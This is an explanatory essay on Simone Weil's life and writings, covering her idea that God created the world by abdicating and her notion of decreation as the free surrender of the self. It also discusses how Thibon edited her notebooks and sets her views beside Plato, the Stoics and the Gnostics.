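# Simone Weil on decreation and on creation as God's abdication

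## Who was Simone Weil, and where did she write about creation?

Simone Weil (1909–1943) was a French philosopher, schoolteacher and political activist who turned to Christian mysticism in the last years of her life. In those years she came to see creation as closer to an abdication than to the exercise of power that believers usually picture. God, who was everything, gave up being everything and gave up ruling so that something else could exist. She thought human beings could respond in kind by freely surrendering the self's claim to be the centre of the world. She called this response "decreation", which she defined in *Gravity and Grace* (Weil, 1952) as making "something created pass into the uncreated". The definition is hard to interpret, partly because of the state in which she left her writings.

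### Life

Weil grew up in Paris in a comfortable, secular Jewish family. René Le Senne, one of her teachers, showed her that a contradiction can be a useful obstacle because it makes the mind work harder. Émile Chartier, who wrote under the name Alain and taught her from October 1925, took his pupils through Plato, Marcus Aurelius, Descartes, Spinoza and Kant. Alain was an agnostic, and Weil was too at the time. In her dissertation on Descartes (1929–30), she replaced "I think, therefore I am" with "I can, therefore I am". She argued that the self discovers itself as a power to act, then discovers that this power is limited, which she took as a sign of something all-powerful beyond it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* (2018), self-knowledge for her always included the admission that one is not God. So she had linked having power with not being God before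 she had religious faith. The God of the dissertation is still simply omnipotent, though, and her idea that God gives up power came later.

From 1931 Weil taught in secondary schools and wrote for workers' groups. In a long 1934 essay, "Reflections Concerning the Causes of Liberty and Social Oppression", she argued that power weighs as pitilessly on those who command as on those who obey. She then took leave from teaching to work as an unskilled labourer in Paris factories. Gustave Thibon, the friend who later edited her notebooks, remembered this as a year at Renault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the labour at around 24 weeks, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* adds a second employer, Alsthom. She was surprised that humiliation in the factory made her and the women beside her tired and docile rather than rebellious, and she called their condition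 slavery. The experience led her to one of her central terms, *malheur*, translated as "affliction", which means bodily pain, psychological agony and social degradation all at once.

Three encounters with Christianity followed, though she never accepted baptism. In August 1935, watching a religious procession in a Portuguese fishing village, she became convinced that Christianity is the religion of slaves and that she belonged among them. In April 1937, in the chapel at Assisi where St Francis had prayed, something "stronger than I" compelled her to kneel. At Easter 1938 she attended services at the Benedictine abbey of Solesmes with violent headaches and found a pure joy in the Gregorian chant. An Englishman she met there introduced her to George Herbert's poem "Love". While reciting it during another headache, she felt that Christ came down and took possession of her. Her descriptions of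 being compelled and possessed are odd, since she would later hold that God enters a soul only with its consent.

Weil was a pacifist for most of the 1930s, though in 1936 she joined an anarchist brigade in Spain until a burn forced her to return home. She gave up pacifism in 1939. In June 1940 she fled Paris with her parents and settled in Marseille. There she met Joseph-Marie Perrin, a Dominican priest, who discussed baptism with her at length and sent her to Thibon, a Catholic writer with a farm in the Ardèche. She picked grapes in the autumn of 1941, and in 1942 sailed with her parents to New York by way of Morocco. She filled many notebooks in both Marseille and New York. By 1943 she was in London, working for the Free French, the exiled movement led by Charles de Gaulle, and in four months she wrote some 800 printed pages. She had tuberculosis and refused to eat more than she believed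 people in occupied France were getting. She died at Ashford, in Kent, on 24 August 1943, aged 34. The coroner's verdict was suicide by self-starvation, but her biographers say that she was gravely ill and that her insistence on sharing a hardship made the illness fatal.

### What she left, and what Thibon made of it

In her lifetime Weil published essays in small journals but no book. Early in 1942, at a railway station, she gave Thibon a portfolio of about a dozen thick exercise books. In a letter from Oran, which he printed in his introduction to *Gravity and Grace*, she told him that the ideas in them now belonged to him. She hoped they would appear one day in one of his works, altered to "reflect your likeness". If he heard nothing of her for three or four years, she wrote, he could consider himself their owner. He learned of her death in November 1944. In 1947 the Paris publisher Plon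 published his selection from the exercise books as *La pesanteur et la grâce*, under her name.

Thibon considered printing the notes in the order Weil wrote them, but instead sorted them by subject into 39 short chapters and chose the titles himself. "Decreation" is the ninth. Weil wrote its sentences, but she did not choose their order or group them into a chapter.

The legal scholar Ronald Collins has been the book's most forceful critic. In *The Famous Book She Never Wrote*, published in the Washington Independent Review of Books, he doubts that Thibon had the right to publish, since Weil's death within the stated period may have left the notebooks to her parents. He also thinks the selection made her look more Catholic than she was. His *The Radical Weil and the Rightist Thibon* contrasts her at length with Thibon, a convert of firm doctrine with ties to the Vichy regime. Thibon left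 out entries such as the one calling the Church a "totalitarian Great Beast", after Plato's image for a society that people worship. This charge is only partly fair, because Thibon mentions the phrase in his introduction and argues with it. He did not conceal her opinion, though anyone who skips the introduction will miss it. The book's defenders compare it with *Culture and Value*, G. H. von Wright's well-regarded selection from Wittgenstein's notebooks.

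Another of Collins's complaints matters more for the idea of decreation. Thibon tried to explain a complex notion by collecting disconnected remarks, as if enough of them would make the meaning clear. The "Decreation" chapter contains the definition, a contrast with destruction, and an observation about a woman looking in a mirror. In one entry Weil is grateful that she finds the slightest action so difficult, and in another she prays to become nothing. Neither a prayer nor a note to oneself about a bad day is a thesis. Some of the entries may not even record what she believed, because she made it a working rule to look, as soon as she had thought something, for the way in which the contrary is true.

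Readers can now check Thibon's selection in *Gravity and Grace* against Weil's notebooks. Plon published the notebooks in three volumes between 1951 and 1956, though not in Weil's order. *Gravity and Grace* appeared in English in 1952 without its chapter on Israel, which the fiftieth-anniversary edition restored. Arthur Wills translated *The Notebooks* in two volumes (1956), and Richard Rees added *First and Last Notebooks* (1970). Martin Andic compiled a concordance that matches each passage in Thibon's book to its place in the originals. A scholarly edition of Weil's complete works began to appear in French in 1988.

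No text by Weil sets out decreation from beginning to end. In *When Gravity Devalues Grace*, Collins reports the Edinburgh philosopher D. K. Levy's observation that the word appears in none of Weil's well-known essays. Collins concludes that a serious reader should begin with the essays, where Weil developed and disciplined what she had first jotted down, and read the notebooks afterwards.

Weil's essays express the idea of decreation without using the word, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as a passing thought that an editor turned into a doctrine. In the notebooks she writes that we should empty ourselves of the false divinity with which we were born. She repeats the idea in the essay "Forms of the Implicit Love of God", where she explains that emptying ourselves of false divinity means giving up being the centre of the world in imagination and seeing that every other point is equally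 a centre. When a note and an essay agree this closely, the note is good evidence of what she believed. Notes without such support are weaker evidence, however memorable they are.

Four groups of her writings bear on creation and decreation:

- The notebooks, including the part that Thibon excerpted. Here she uses the word "decreation" and puts the idea in its boldest forms.
- "Forms of the Implicit Love of God" (1942), the essay in which she connects God's renunciation in creating with the love of one's neighbour. English readers will find it in the collection *Waiting for God*.
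- "The Love of God and Affliction", from the same collection, on the kind of suffering she had met in the factories.
- The London writings of 1943. The longest is *The Need for Roots*, which Albert Camus published in 1949. Beside it stand a draft statement of human obligations and the essay known in English as "Human Personality", which she began in 1942.

### Gravity, grace, void and necessity

Weil took much of her vocabulary from physics and meant it fairly literally. She used *necessity* to mean the impersonal cause, limit and chance that govern the world once God has withdrawn from it, and *gravity* to mean the pull of that necessity inside a person. She thought all the natural movements of the soul obey laws like those of falling bodies: people expand and dominate where they can, and try to recover whatever they lose.

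Weil wrote that we fill an emptiness in ourselves by creating one in somebody else. Her plainest example comes from her own life. When her headaches were at their worst, she felt an intense longing to hit somebody else in exactly the same part of the forehead. She did not do it, but several times she gave in enough to say something hurtful. She thought the pull was so strong because passing pain on does bring the sufferer relief.

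Weil used *void* for that emptiness when a person leaves it unfilled. Someone might be wronged and not get even, or do a kindness, receive no thanks, and not quietly congratulate themselves instead, though everything in them wants compensation. People usually fill the emptiness with imagination, because an imagined reward satisfies them as well as a real one. Courtiers would wear themselves out for a smile from Louis XIV, and some believers, she remarked, invent a God who smiles on them. She applied the same idea to power. Starting from the Greek historian Thucydides' sentence that every being, by a necessity of nature, exercises all the power it has, she compared the soul to a gas that spreads through whatever space it is given. She concluded that "not to exercise all the power at one's disposal is to endure the void."

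Weil thought that a soul, like a gas, does not shrink back on its own. When a person does hold back, the cause must be something other than gravity. She called this cause *grace*. It comes from God and is the one exception to the laws she described. Accepting a void is therefore risky, because in the interval there is no reward, natural or supernatural, and a person may fall instead of being helped. She added that nobody should throw themselves into the void on purpose.

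### Contradiction as a tool

These definitions contain a puzzle. Weil wrote that grace can enter only where there is a void to receive it, and that grace itself makes the void, so each seems to need the other first. Most philosophers would drop one of these claims or reconcile them at length, but Weil put both in one sentence and moved on. She did the same with far larger matters, writing that we are creatures and yet in some sense God, and that one should pray to God and also pray with the thought that he does not exist.

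Weil treated contradiction as a test of reality. Daydreams never contradict themselves, she observed, because a daydreamer leaves out whatever does not fit. When we meet two things that we can neither combine nor give up, we have probably met something we did not invent. She thought the right response was to keep looking at both until we could see them from higher up. Greek mathematics gave her a model. The side and diagonal of a square have no common measure, so no ratio of whole numbers expresses their relation, and it looks like nonsense to anyone who thinks only in whole numbers. Eudoxus devised a wider theory of proportion that includes both lengths. Weil also pictured a walker on a hillside who sees first a lake and then, a few steps on, a forest, and who must climb to see the two together. But she added that the mountain is made of air, so the walker cannot climb it and has to be drawn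 up. In her view, the mind can hold a contradiction steady, but the resolution comes from outside, whereas for Hegel thought produces its own synthesis.

One worry is that this method would excuse anything. A contradiction ordinarily shows that one of the premises is false, so a writer who welcomes contradictions can keep her mistakes and call them mysteries. Weil saw the danger, since she asked in her notebooks what separates a right union of opposites from a wrong one. She answered that a wrong union stays on the level of the quarrel. If the oppressed are given domination, for example, the cycle of domination and oppression continues. A right union reaches a higher level, as when law binds both parties.

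The answer works well for politics, where anyone can inspect the law and see whether it binds both sides. It is much harder to apply to the contradiction that occupied her most, between the goodness of God and a world ruled by a necessity indifferent to good. For her, the higher level in this case was the crucified Christ, but readers who do not share her faith cannot independently check that goodness and necessity meet in him.

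## What did Weil mean by saying that God created the world by abdicating?

Weil's idea that God abdicated is her attempt to explain how a wholly good God could have made a world that operates without regard to goodness.

### The argument

Weil's remarks on creation are scattered, but put in order they make a short argument:

1. Before creation God is all there is, and everything good and real is in him.
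2. A created world has to be something other than God.
3. While God is everything, nothing other than God can exist.
4. So God can create only by ceasing to be everything.

Weil's account depends mostly on the claim that nothing else can exist while God is everything, which she expressed in two ways in *Gravity and Grace*. She wrote that "God could create only by hiding himself," because otherwise there would be nothing but himself. She also wrote that there is a "deifugal" force, since otherwise all would be God. She formed the word like "centrifugal", so it means a force that carries things away from God. Without it, creatures would sink back into God, as a planet with no motion of its own would fall into the sun.

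In "Forms of the Implicit Love of God", an essay in *Attente de Dieu* (translated as *Waiting for God*), Weil (1942) concluded that creation is an act of withdrawal and renunciation by God, the opposite of self-expansion. She held that God and all the creatures together are less than God alone. God accepted this diminution and allowed things to exist that are other than himself and worth infinitely less.

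If God's worth is infinite and the world's is finite, the two together should equal God's worth alone, because adding a finite amount to an infinite one changes nothing. So the small worth of creatures cannot explain why God and creatures together are less than God alone. Weil explains the loss separately, by saying that God "emptied a part of being of himself". *Awaiting God*, a newer English translation whose version of the passage appears in Goodreads' *Awaiting God Quotes*, says instead that God emptied himself of part of his being, as though he had lost a piece of himself. In Weil's French, God withdraws from a part of being, and creatures live in the part he has left.

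Making room for other things is different from giving up command over them. A landlord can let a flat and still decide when the tenant may have visitors. Weil treated the two as one act, and her remarks about human power in the same essay suggest why. She wrote that when one person is strong and another is entirely weak, there are no longer two wills to reconcile. The strong person wills, and the weak one undergoes it like matter in somebody's hands. By the same reasoning, if God commanded everything, there would be only one will in the universe, and his creatures would be distinct from him in name only.

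Weil also reached this conclusion by starting from the world. She argued that because pure good is found nowhere in it, either God is not all-powerful, or he is not absolutely good, or he does not command everywhere he has the power to. She chose the last. This argument leads only to the conclusion that God holds back, so she had to appeal to love to explain why.

### Creation and crucifixion

Abdication, unlike defeat, is the ruler's choice. In the essay, Weil wrote of God's "voluntary effacement". In one of the New York notebooks in *First and Last Notebooks*, she wrote that creation is an abdication, and that God is all-powerful in the sense that he abdicates voluntarily, knowing and willing what will follow.

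God could not have created the world out of a need for company. Weil wrote that perfect joy already exists in God and that her own share in it could add nothing. She compared creation to a father giving his child something so that the child can give him a birthday present. The father ends up no richer, and a stranger might call the exchange pointless. God hopes to get back the creature's free surrender of the self, which Weil called decreation.

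The model for a God who gives himself up came from a hymn that Paul quotes in his letter to the Philippians. In it Christ, who was in the form of God, empties himself and takes the form of a slave. Theologians call this self-emptying *kenosis*, from the Greek verb in the hymn. Matheson (2025) argues in *The Madness of Love* that the hymn is the key to decreation and to the words Weil grouped around it, such as renunciation, obedience and slavery. Weil certainly had the hymn in mind when she wrote about creation, because she said that God had already emptied himself of his divinity in creating the world. She added that this is why St John speaks of a Lamb slain since the world began.

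Weil saw the crucifixion less as a way of repairing the world than as an open display of the abdication God had been carrying out since creation. Christians have usually told a different story, in which God made a good world, human beings spoiled it, and Christ came to repair the damage.

She worked out the connection in "The Love of God and Affliction", starting from the Christian doctrine of the Trinity, on which God is Father, Son and Spirit and so loves himself before he loves anything else. Weil observed that people who love each other want to be so close that they become one being, and also want a love so strong that it would not weaken if half the globe separated them. Human beings can have neither, but God has both. God is one, and God is also separated from God by an infinite distance, since the Son on the cross feels that the Father has abandoned him and still loves him. Weil thought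 that the Creation, the Incarnation and the Passion together open this distance, and she identified it with the universe. On her account, space, time and the mechanism that governs matter are the distance between God and God, and a human being is a point in it.

This makes separation a form of love, so God's absence from the world need not mean that he is indifferent to it. More uncomfortably, if the universe exists so that God can love God across it, human beings seem to matter mainly as something that love has to cross. Weil goes that far in a note in *Gravity and Grace*, where she writes that God can love only himself and that his love for us is love for himself through us. She withdrew neither this claim nor her statement in "Forms of the Implicit Love of God" that God denied himself "in our favour", which sounds like a gift to creatures for their own sake.

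### What governs the world instead

Weil wrote that God brings the universe into existence by consenting not to command it, although he has the power to do so. He lets two things reign in his place. One is the mechanical necessity of matter, including the "psychic matter" of the soul. The other is the autonomy that thinking persons must have in order to be persons. Because the soul's gravity belongs to necessity, little freedom remains. Weil compared human beings to plants whose only choice is whether to stand in the light.

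Weil thought a loving God put necessity in charge, rather than something gentler, because necessity protects creatures from him. In *Gravity and Grace*, she called it a "screen" that God sets between himself and us so that we can exist. If his love reached us directly, without space, time and matter in the way, we would evaporate like water in the sun, leaving too little of an "I" for anyone to surrender freely. This second reason for the withdrawal is better than the argument from fullness because it doesn't require God to take up room, only that nobody who faced absolute good unprotected could keep a standpoint of their own from which to accept or refuse it.

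Weil thought that a barrier such as a screen can also connect what it separates. She pictured two prisoners in neighbouring cells who can talk only by knocking on the wall between them. In a similar image, a blindfolded person whose hands are chained to a stick feels only the stick, yet perceives a wall that it touches. If the natural world is like the stick or the prisoners' wall, then a person who wants to reach God should attend to necessity itself rather than look for gaps in it where God might have broken through.

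Weil found this impartial necessity in the Gospels. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus says that the Father makes the sun rise on the evil and the good and sends rain on the just and the unjust. Weil wrote the first half of the saying in her notebook and added beneath it that "God makes himself necessity," whereas preachers usually take the saying as a lesson in generosity. If rain fell only on the fields of the just, it would depend on merit and would no longer be rain as we know it.

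Weil's idea of providence follows from this. She wrote that God, by his providence, willed necessity as a blind mechanism. In *The Need for Roots* she used the same idea to criticize believers who look for God's hand in particular events, arguing that providence is the order of the world itself rather than a series of adjustments to it. Her favourite illustration was the sea, which is no less beautiful to us because ships sometimes sink in it. If the sea changed the movement of its waves to spare a boat, it would be a creature that discerns and chooses, and it would lose the perfect obedience to every outside pressure that makes it beautiful. For the same reason, she listed belief in "the providential ordering of events" among the consolations that a person should leave aside, by which she meant the hope that events have been arranged for somebody's benefit.

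"Providence" may no longer be the right word. It ordinarily means that God makes things turn out well for someone, and an order that drowns people indiscriminately does not do that. Weil replied that the order looks different from another viewpoint. A passenger in a storm feels each jolt in the stomach, while the captain takes in wind, current, swell and the set of the boat as one combination. Similarly, someone who could view the world from outside space and time would see that what looked like brute necessity is matter obeying God. She thought people could learn to see it this way, as they learn to read or to practise a trade, and that the training hurts. But the comparison is imperfect, because the captain uses what he sees to keep the passengers alive, while Weil's trained observer learns only to love the storm.

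### What she took from Plato and the Stoics

The closed, lawful world in which this happens is Greek. Thibon remembered that Weil venerated Plato above all and read him as thoroughly Christian. Her account of creation owes most to the *Timaeus*, Plato's dialogue on the making of the world. In it, a divine craftsman, who is good and therefore free of envy, wants everything to be as much like himself as possible, and he shapes the world after an eternal model. His power is limited, because the world comes from reason and necessity together, and reason governs by *persuading* necessity to bring most things to the best result.

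Weil kept Plato's two principles and his idea that the good works by persuasion and never by force, but she changed the order of events. Plato's craftsman finds necessity already there and does what he can with it, as a carpenter works with the grain of the wood, so necessity explains why the world is no better than it is. Weil's God is everything, so he has no such material to work with. Necessity governs only because he has abdicated and accepted it as a limit on himself.

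Weil took from the Stoics the attitude that suits such a world. They held that one rational order governs every event, so that fate and providence are the same, and that a wise person accepts this order willingly. Weil called Greek Stoicism marvellous, described it as almost entirely a love of the world's beauty, and thought early Christianity was infinitely close to it. But she disagreed with the Stoics about where God is. They believed that God pervades the world as its active principle and is therefore at work in a storm, whereas she saw the storm as matter obeying a God who has withdrawn, and whom a person has to love through it without meeting him in it. Her note that God makes himself necessity nearly erases this difference, but in her essays she places the true centre of the world outside the world.

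### How a God who has withdrawn can be present

Weil wrote that creation is perpetual and that at each moment our existence *is* God's love for us. God therefore cannot have left the world the way an engineer builds a machine and walks away, because a world whose maker had truly left would stop existing.

Her solution, in the "Decreation" chapter of *Gravity and Grace*, is to distinguish two ways in which God is present. He is present as Creator in everything as soon as it exists, but as Spirit only where a creature cooperates. She supported this with St Augustine's saying that he who created us without our help will not save us without our consent. Grima therefore puts it too strongly, at least for this passage, in describing her idea of creation as the withdrawal of God's omnipresence. God remains everywhere as the source of existence and withholds only his presence as Spirit until a creature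 consents to it.

In "The Love of God and Affliction" Weil told the story of that agreement. God crosses the infinity of space and time and comes to the soul like a beggar. If the soul ignores him, he comes back again and again, but one day he stops coming. If the soul consents, God puts a small seed in it and goes away, and from then on both only have to wait. The seed grows by itself, painfully, until the soul loves with a love that is not its own.

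Weil made the same point without the parable in the statement of human obligations she drafted in London, part of which PBS's *The Question of God* reproduces. She held that good can come down among people only through minds that turn their attention and love towards the good outside this world. The one condition is consent, and nobody may assume that any human being is unable to give it. By then she used "consent" to mean freedom itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her time in the factories changed her idea of freedom from the absence of constraint to the ability to obey willingly.

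After abdicating, God still holds everything in existence, and he can act for good inside the world through people who let him. Caum (2011), in *God Steps Back, God Comes Down*, stresses that human beings cannot climb to God and that every approach begins with him.

But God does not always act like a beggar. In "Forms of the Implicit Love of God", Weil called the soul's natural love of beauty the trap that God most often uses. She gave the example of Persephone, who in Greek myth reached for a narcissus, fell into the hands of a god and ate the pomegranate seed that bound her to him for good. The seed that God plants in a consenting soul is the cross, and Weil admitted that we would not have said yes if we had known what it was. Consent that depends on ignorance seems hard to reconcile with a God who refuses to force anyone. Her best defence is that she calls it a "nuptial yes", since people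 who marry never know what they are agreeing to, and we do not usually think them unfree for that reason. But two people who marry are equally ignorant, whereas God knows what the seed will become.

### Is a God who abdicates still almighty?

Most Christians, Jews and Muslims hold that God is omnipotent, and Weil seems to deny this. According to Hermida, Weil sees creation as God's surrender of his omnipotence. If God surrendered his omnipotence, he is no longer omnipotent, and so he is not the God these believers worship.

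Weil's essay supports a milder reading. She wrote that the true God is all-powerful but does not command everywhere he has the power to. "Has" is in the present tense, so God still has the power he leaves unused, just as a parent who lets a grown-up daughter make her own mistakes could still interfere. On this reading God remains omnipotent, because omnipotence concerns what he *can* do.

The milder reading weakens the word "abdication", since a king who can take back his throne whenever he likes has not really given it up. The New York notebook is harsher than the essay. In it, Weil wrote that God, being the creator, is not all-powerful, and she preserved his omnipotence only by adding that he chose to give it up. If God cannot undo that choice, he was once almighty but no longer is. This is a version of an old puzzle about whether an almighty being could make something that it could not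 afterwards control.

Her belief that creation is perpetual offers a way between the two. If God creates at every moment, he also abdicates at every moment, like someone who keeps a promise day after day while remaining able to break it. The renunciation is then real, even though God loses none of his power. But this does not explain how he became *less* by abdicating, since keeping a promise does not make a person less.

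### Is withdrawal only a picture?

Weil believed that God is outside space and time and that he created both. To withdraw is to move from one place to another, so God cannot have withdrawn to make room for the world, since there was no space until the world existed.

The Jewish mystic Isaac Luria, who taught in Galilee in the sixteenth century, had a strikingly similar idea called *tzimtzum*, Hebrew for "contraction" or "withdrawal". According to My Jewish Learning's *God's Withdrawal*, creatures could not exist where God is, because his being would swallow them up, so he drew back his light on every side from a central point and left an empty space for the world. Weil had a secular upbringing, and scholars have not established that she knew Luria's teaching, so she may well have arrived at the idea on her own.

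Weil knew that she was using images. In a closely related image, God brings us into being by thinking of us. Weil said that this way of picturing creation is human and therefore false, but that it contains some truth. The question is how much truth remains in the image of God's withdrawal once we remove the idea of space from it.

Much of this idea can be stated literally, without mentioning space. The claim that God has withdrawn from command means that events follow from their causes, whatever God would prefer in each case, and that people's choices are their own. The claim that he hides means that nothing in the world compels anyone to recognise him.

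The statement that God gave up *being* everything is harder to translate. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose work became the standard for Catholic teaching, held that God is in all things as the cause of their existence. On that view God and creatures never compete for room, and God can be wholly present to a tree without making it any less a tree. Weil agreed, writing that God is present as Creator in everything that exists. If so, he did not need to leave for trees to exist. Her argument from fullness fails here because it treats being as a quantity that God had all of, so that anyone else's share must be taken from his.

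Weil's claim that creation diminished God is also hard to defend. She held that the joy in God is perfect and infinite and that nothing a creature does can lessen it. If that joy never changes, we can't name anything that God has lost. She might have answered that this is one of the contradictions to keep looking at, but a reader can fairly object that she has not shown what it means for God to be diminished. The argument from the screen avoids this problem because it needs only a God who hides and declines to rule.

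### Is creation a fall?

If the world came about through a loss in God, it is natural to conclude that it would have been better for there to be no world. The Gnostics, religious groups that flourished from the second century, taught something similar. In their myths, the material world is the work of an ignorant or hostile lesser creator, or the result of an accident within the divine realm. The soul is a spark of God trapped in matter, and it has to return to the divine realm.

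Many passages in Weil's notebooks sound like this. She wrote that we are born the wrong way up, and that to restore order is "to undo the creature in us". She also wrote that God's gift of existence is bad and fatal for anyone who accepts it, and that its virtue appears only when one refuses it. In one entry she placed her true "I" behind a curtain, on God's side, and said that it *is* God. She also mourned the medieval culture of Languedoc, which a crusade destroyed in the thirteenth century. Languedoc was the home of the Cathars, who thought that an evil power had made the material world.

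Weil disagreed with the Gnostics, however, on the question that mattered most to them. She believed that the one good God, not a second maker, created the world deliberately and out of love. She did not despise matter either. In "The Love of God and Affliction", she presented it as a perfect model for human beings because it obeys God completely, and wrote that it deserves the tenderness a lover feels for a needle once used by the woman he has lost. She saw sin as looking in the wrong direction, not as a distance from God. Her complaint that Christianity had almost forgotten how to love the world's beauty also shows that she did not think the world a prison.

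Weil distrusted the created self. Her account of creation is more favourable to stones and waves than to people, because people claim to be the centre of things. The charge of Gnosticism is therefore wrong about her view of the universe, but it has some force against her view of the "I", whose existence apart from God she sometimes treated as a mistake to put right.

This also affects how Weil could justify creation, which she thought needed justifying. In "Forms of the Implicit Love of God", she wrote that God denied himself for us so that we could deny ourselves for him, and that this response, which we are free to refuse, is the only possible justification for the folly of creating. She therefore made the worth of creation depend on a response that God cannot compel. She could not say that the world was worth making even if nobody in it ever turned to God, as a Christian who thinks creatures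 are good in their own right could.

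## What is decreation, and does it destroy the self?

Weil thought that only a creature's free response could justify creation, and she called that response decreation. She defined decreation as making something created pass "into the uncreated", and destruction as making it pass "into nothingness". In Christian thought only God is uncreated, so decreation is a return to God, while destruction is simply loss. In a notebook entry that Matheson quotes, Weil called destruction "the opposite extreme of de-creation."

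### Why destruction is a substitute

Weil called destruction a "blameworthy substitute" for decreation. The two can look much the same from outside, because someone who has freely stopped insisting on their own importance asks for as little as someone whom years of humiliation have taught to expect nothing. Decreation requires a person's own consent, and the humiliated women Weil worked beside in the factories had not consented to their condition.

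Weil applied the same reasoning to people's homes and countries. In the "Decreation" chapter, she told herself to uproot herself and go into exile from every earthly country, but wrote that uprooting other people, from the outside, is only an "ersatz" of decreation and results in unreality. A government that deports a village makes its people homeless, and they may cling harder than ever to what they have lost. Matheson notes that by 1936 Weil was already attacking French colonialism for tearing people from their land. Weil also did not think that people could escape the self by merging with a nation or a party, since that only exchanges a small "I" for a large one. She wrote that one must not be "myself" and "still less" be "ourselves".

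Yet Weil also prayed to become nothing, which sounds like what she condemned. She used the image of a seed, which has to die to free the energy inside it for new forms. A germinating seed and a crushed seed both stop being seeds, but only the germinating one becomes a plant. In another entry that Matheson quotes, Weil described an "annihilation in God" that gives the creature fullness of being. So she seems to have used "nothing" to mean no longer being something separate from God. Her critics disagree about whether anyone in that state would still be a person.

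### The false divinity and the power to say "I"

Weil wanted people to empty themselves of a false divinity that comes from seeing the world from one particular position. From there, one's own toothache can matter more than a famine abroad. According to Weil, we have this imaginary divinity so that we can strip ourselves of it, as Christ stripped himself of his real divinity. The two acts are unequal because a human being gives up only an illusion.

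Weil thought that giving up an illusion took anguish as great as really losing everyone one loves, along with one's possessions, abilities and opinions. *Decreation* (Henderson, 2023) uses two examples from her notebooks to help explain the pain. A hungry person wants bread because it nourishes, and stops wanting it when full, so bread is a limited good. Gold is useful only for what it can buy, but people come to want it for itself and believe they could not go on living if a burglar took it. They have turned a limited good into an absolute one. If we treat our families, reputations and opinions the same way, correcting the mistake will feel like losing the things themselves.

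Sometimes Weil asked for more than the correction of a mistake. In the chapter before "Decreation", she wrote that we possess nothing except the power to say "I", because chance can take everything else. Whatever is valuable in us is on loan, so we cannot give it away. The "I" is therefore the one thing we can offer God, and surrendering it is our only free act. She thought every other offering hides an assertion of the self. Someone who gives away a fortune, for example, may keep the satisfaction of being a generous person.

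Weil wrote that we have to give the "I" to God, "in other words, to destroy" it, though elsewhere she rejected that word. Thibon printed this note a few pages before the one that condemns destruction and did not explain how the two fit together. On the milder reading, we give up the claim to be the centre but go on living as particular people. On the harsher reading, we have to disappear as separate people.

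### When affliction destroys the "I" first

Weil's description of people who lose the "I" against their will helps clarify what she meant by the term. Extreme affliction, she wrote, can destroy the "I" from outside. At first the wounded "I" fights back as bitterly as an animal at bay. Once half dead, it wants to be finished off and sinks towards unconsciousness. Its death usually leaves what Weil called "an egoism without an 'I'" rather than selflessness. Such people cling to bare survival, accept food and kindness as a dog or a cat would, and try to get as much as they can.

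Selfishness can outlive the "I", so the two cannot be the same. The "I" is closer to having enough hold on one's own life to be able to give it away. Weil thought that nothing worse could happen to a person than losing the "I", because those who have lost it have nothing left to surrender, to God or to anyone else.

Weil believed that if people have begun to surrender the "I" before affliction strikes, it cannot destroy the "I" from outside. Affliction does that only by provoking a violent revolt, and if they refuse to revolt, for the love of God, the "I" is destroyed from within instead. She called purely external destruction "quasi-infernal". If the soul accepts the destruction with love, the suffering is expiatory. If affliction strikes someone who has no "I" left to lose, that person feels God's absence, as Christ did on the cross, and she called this suffering redemptive.

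Luck plays a large part in whether suffering destroys a person's "I". Weil wrote that how much suffering it takes to break someone is probably a fact of nature, like a gift for mathematics, so nobody should be proud of holding out. She thought injustice usually produces "quasi-damned souls" rather than martyrs. Other people can do nothing for a dead "I", but they can never be sure it is dead rather than unconscious. Love without a trace of condescension may revive it. The revival hurts, and she thought this explained why people who have fallen very low sometimes hate those who help them. Her ideal helper therefore gives up their own "I" while trying to restore someone else's, which would make no sense if she thought an "I" was worthless.

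### The pencil and the landscape

In the chapter "Self-Effacement", Weil imagined feeling a table, blindfolded, with the point of a pencil. Her fingers touch only the pencil, but she perceives the table. She wanted to be for Christ what the pencil is for her. She wrote that God needs our consent to perceive his own creation through us. If she knew how to withdraw from her own soul, the table in front of her would have the "incomparable good fortune of being seen by God". In her image of the blind man who feels objects with the end of his stick, the stick is life's circumstances, through which a human being can feel God. The pencil image reverses this, since the human being is now the instrument through which God can feel the world.

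The image of the pencil supports the milder reading of decreation. The pencil must exist, or the hand would feel nothing, and it must not bend or wobble, or the hand would feel the pencil instead of the table. Its position matters too. Weil found it hard to believe that God loved her, but easy to believe that he loved the view of creation from the exact point where she stood. In the next chapter she wrote that every perfectly obedient creature is a "unique, irreplaceable" form of God's presence in the world. Decreation therefore leaves something individual in place, at least a point of view. But because a pencil cannot refuse, the image leaves out consent, the condition Weil cared about most.

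Later in the chapter Weil wrote of wanting "to see a landscape as it is when I am not there". Taken literally, this is impossible. A landscape is land as it looks from somewhere, with some hills near and others far away, and if nobody is there, no hill is near or far. But a few lines earlier she had expressed a more coherent wish, that the world should not fade from her view but should stop showing itself to her *personally*. A tired walker sees a slope as a strain on the legs, and its owner may see it as a sum of money. If they put these concerns aside, they will still see the slope, and probably see it better.

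Weil went on to write that wherever she is, she disturbs the silence of heaven and earth by her breathing and the beating of her heart. The harsher reading fits this passage better, because she could not put aside her heartbeat as she could her self-concern.

### Attention as daily practice

The daily practice of decreation is *attention*, which means suspending one's own thoughts and projects so that something else can appear as it is. Weil did not expect anyone to surrender the "I" in one heroic act. She contrasted attention with willpower. The will moves muscles, she wrote, so she could will her hand to lie flat on a table, but nobody becomes good or solves a geometry problem by clenching their jaw.

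For Weil, attention in its pure form was prayer. Any school exercise, whether a Latin prose or a geometry problem, could be training for it, provided the pupil did not want an answer too badly. People hate to have worked for nothing, so they settle for a result even if it distorts the truth. Weil traced this to the same horror of the void that makes people seek compensation when somebody wrongs them. Pupils who can put up with not knowing are practising, in a small way, leaving a void unfilled.

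Attention weakens the "I" indirectly. Someone who fights their own vanity all day is still thinking about themselves, so Weil concluded that she had to turn her attention from everything she called "I" to something else. She observed that perfect joy works this way, because its object fills the soul and leaves no room for saying "I". Her joy in the chant at Solesmes, during a headache, may have been an example. She also thought that strictly carrying out ordinary duties gradually wears away the ropes that tie a person to the centre.

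Attention to other people matters most. Weil wrote that it is enough to know that a hungry man "really exists as much as I do", and the rest follows by itself. Palle Yourgrau explains what she argued against by comparing ordinary desire to eating. Food becomes part of whoever eats it, and much of what we call love treats friends and lovers similarly, but contemplation leaves the other person as they are.

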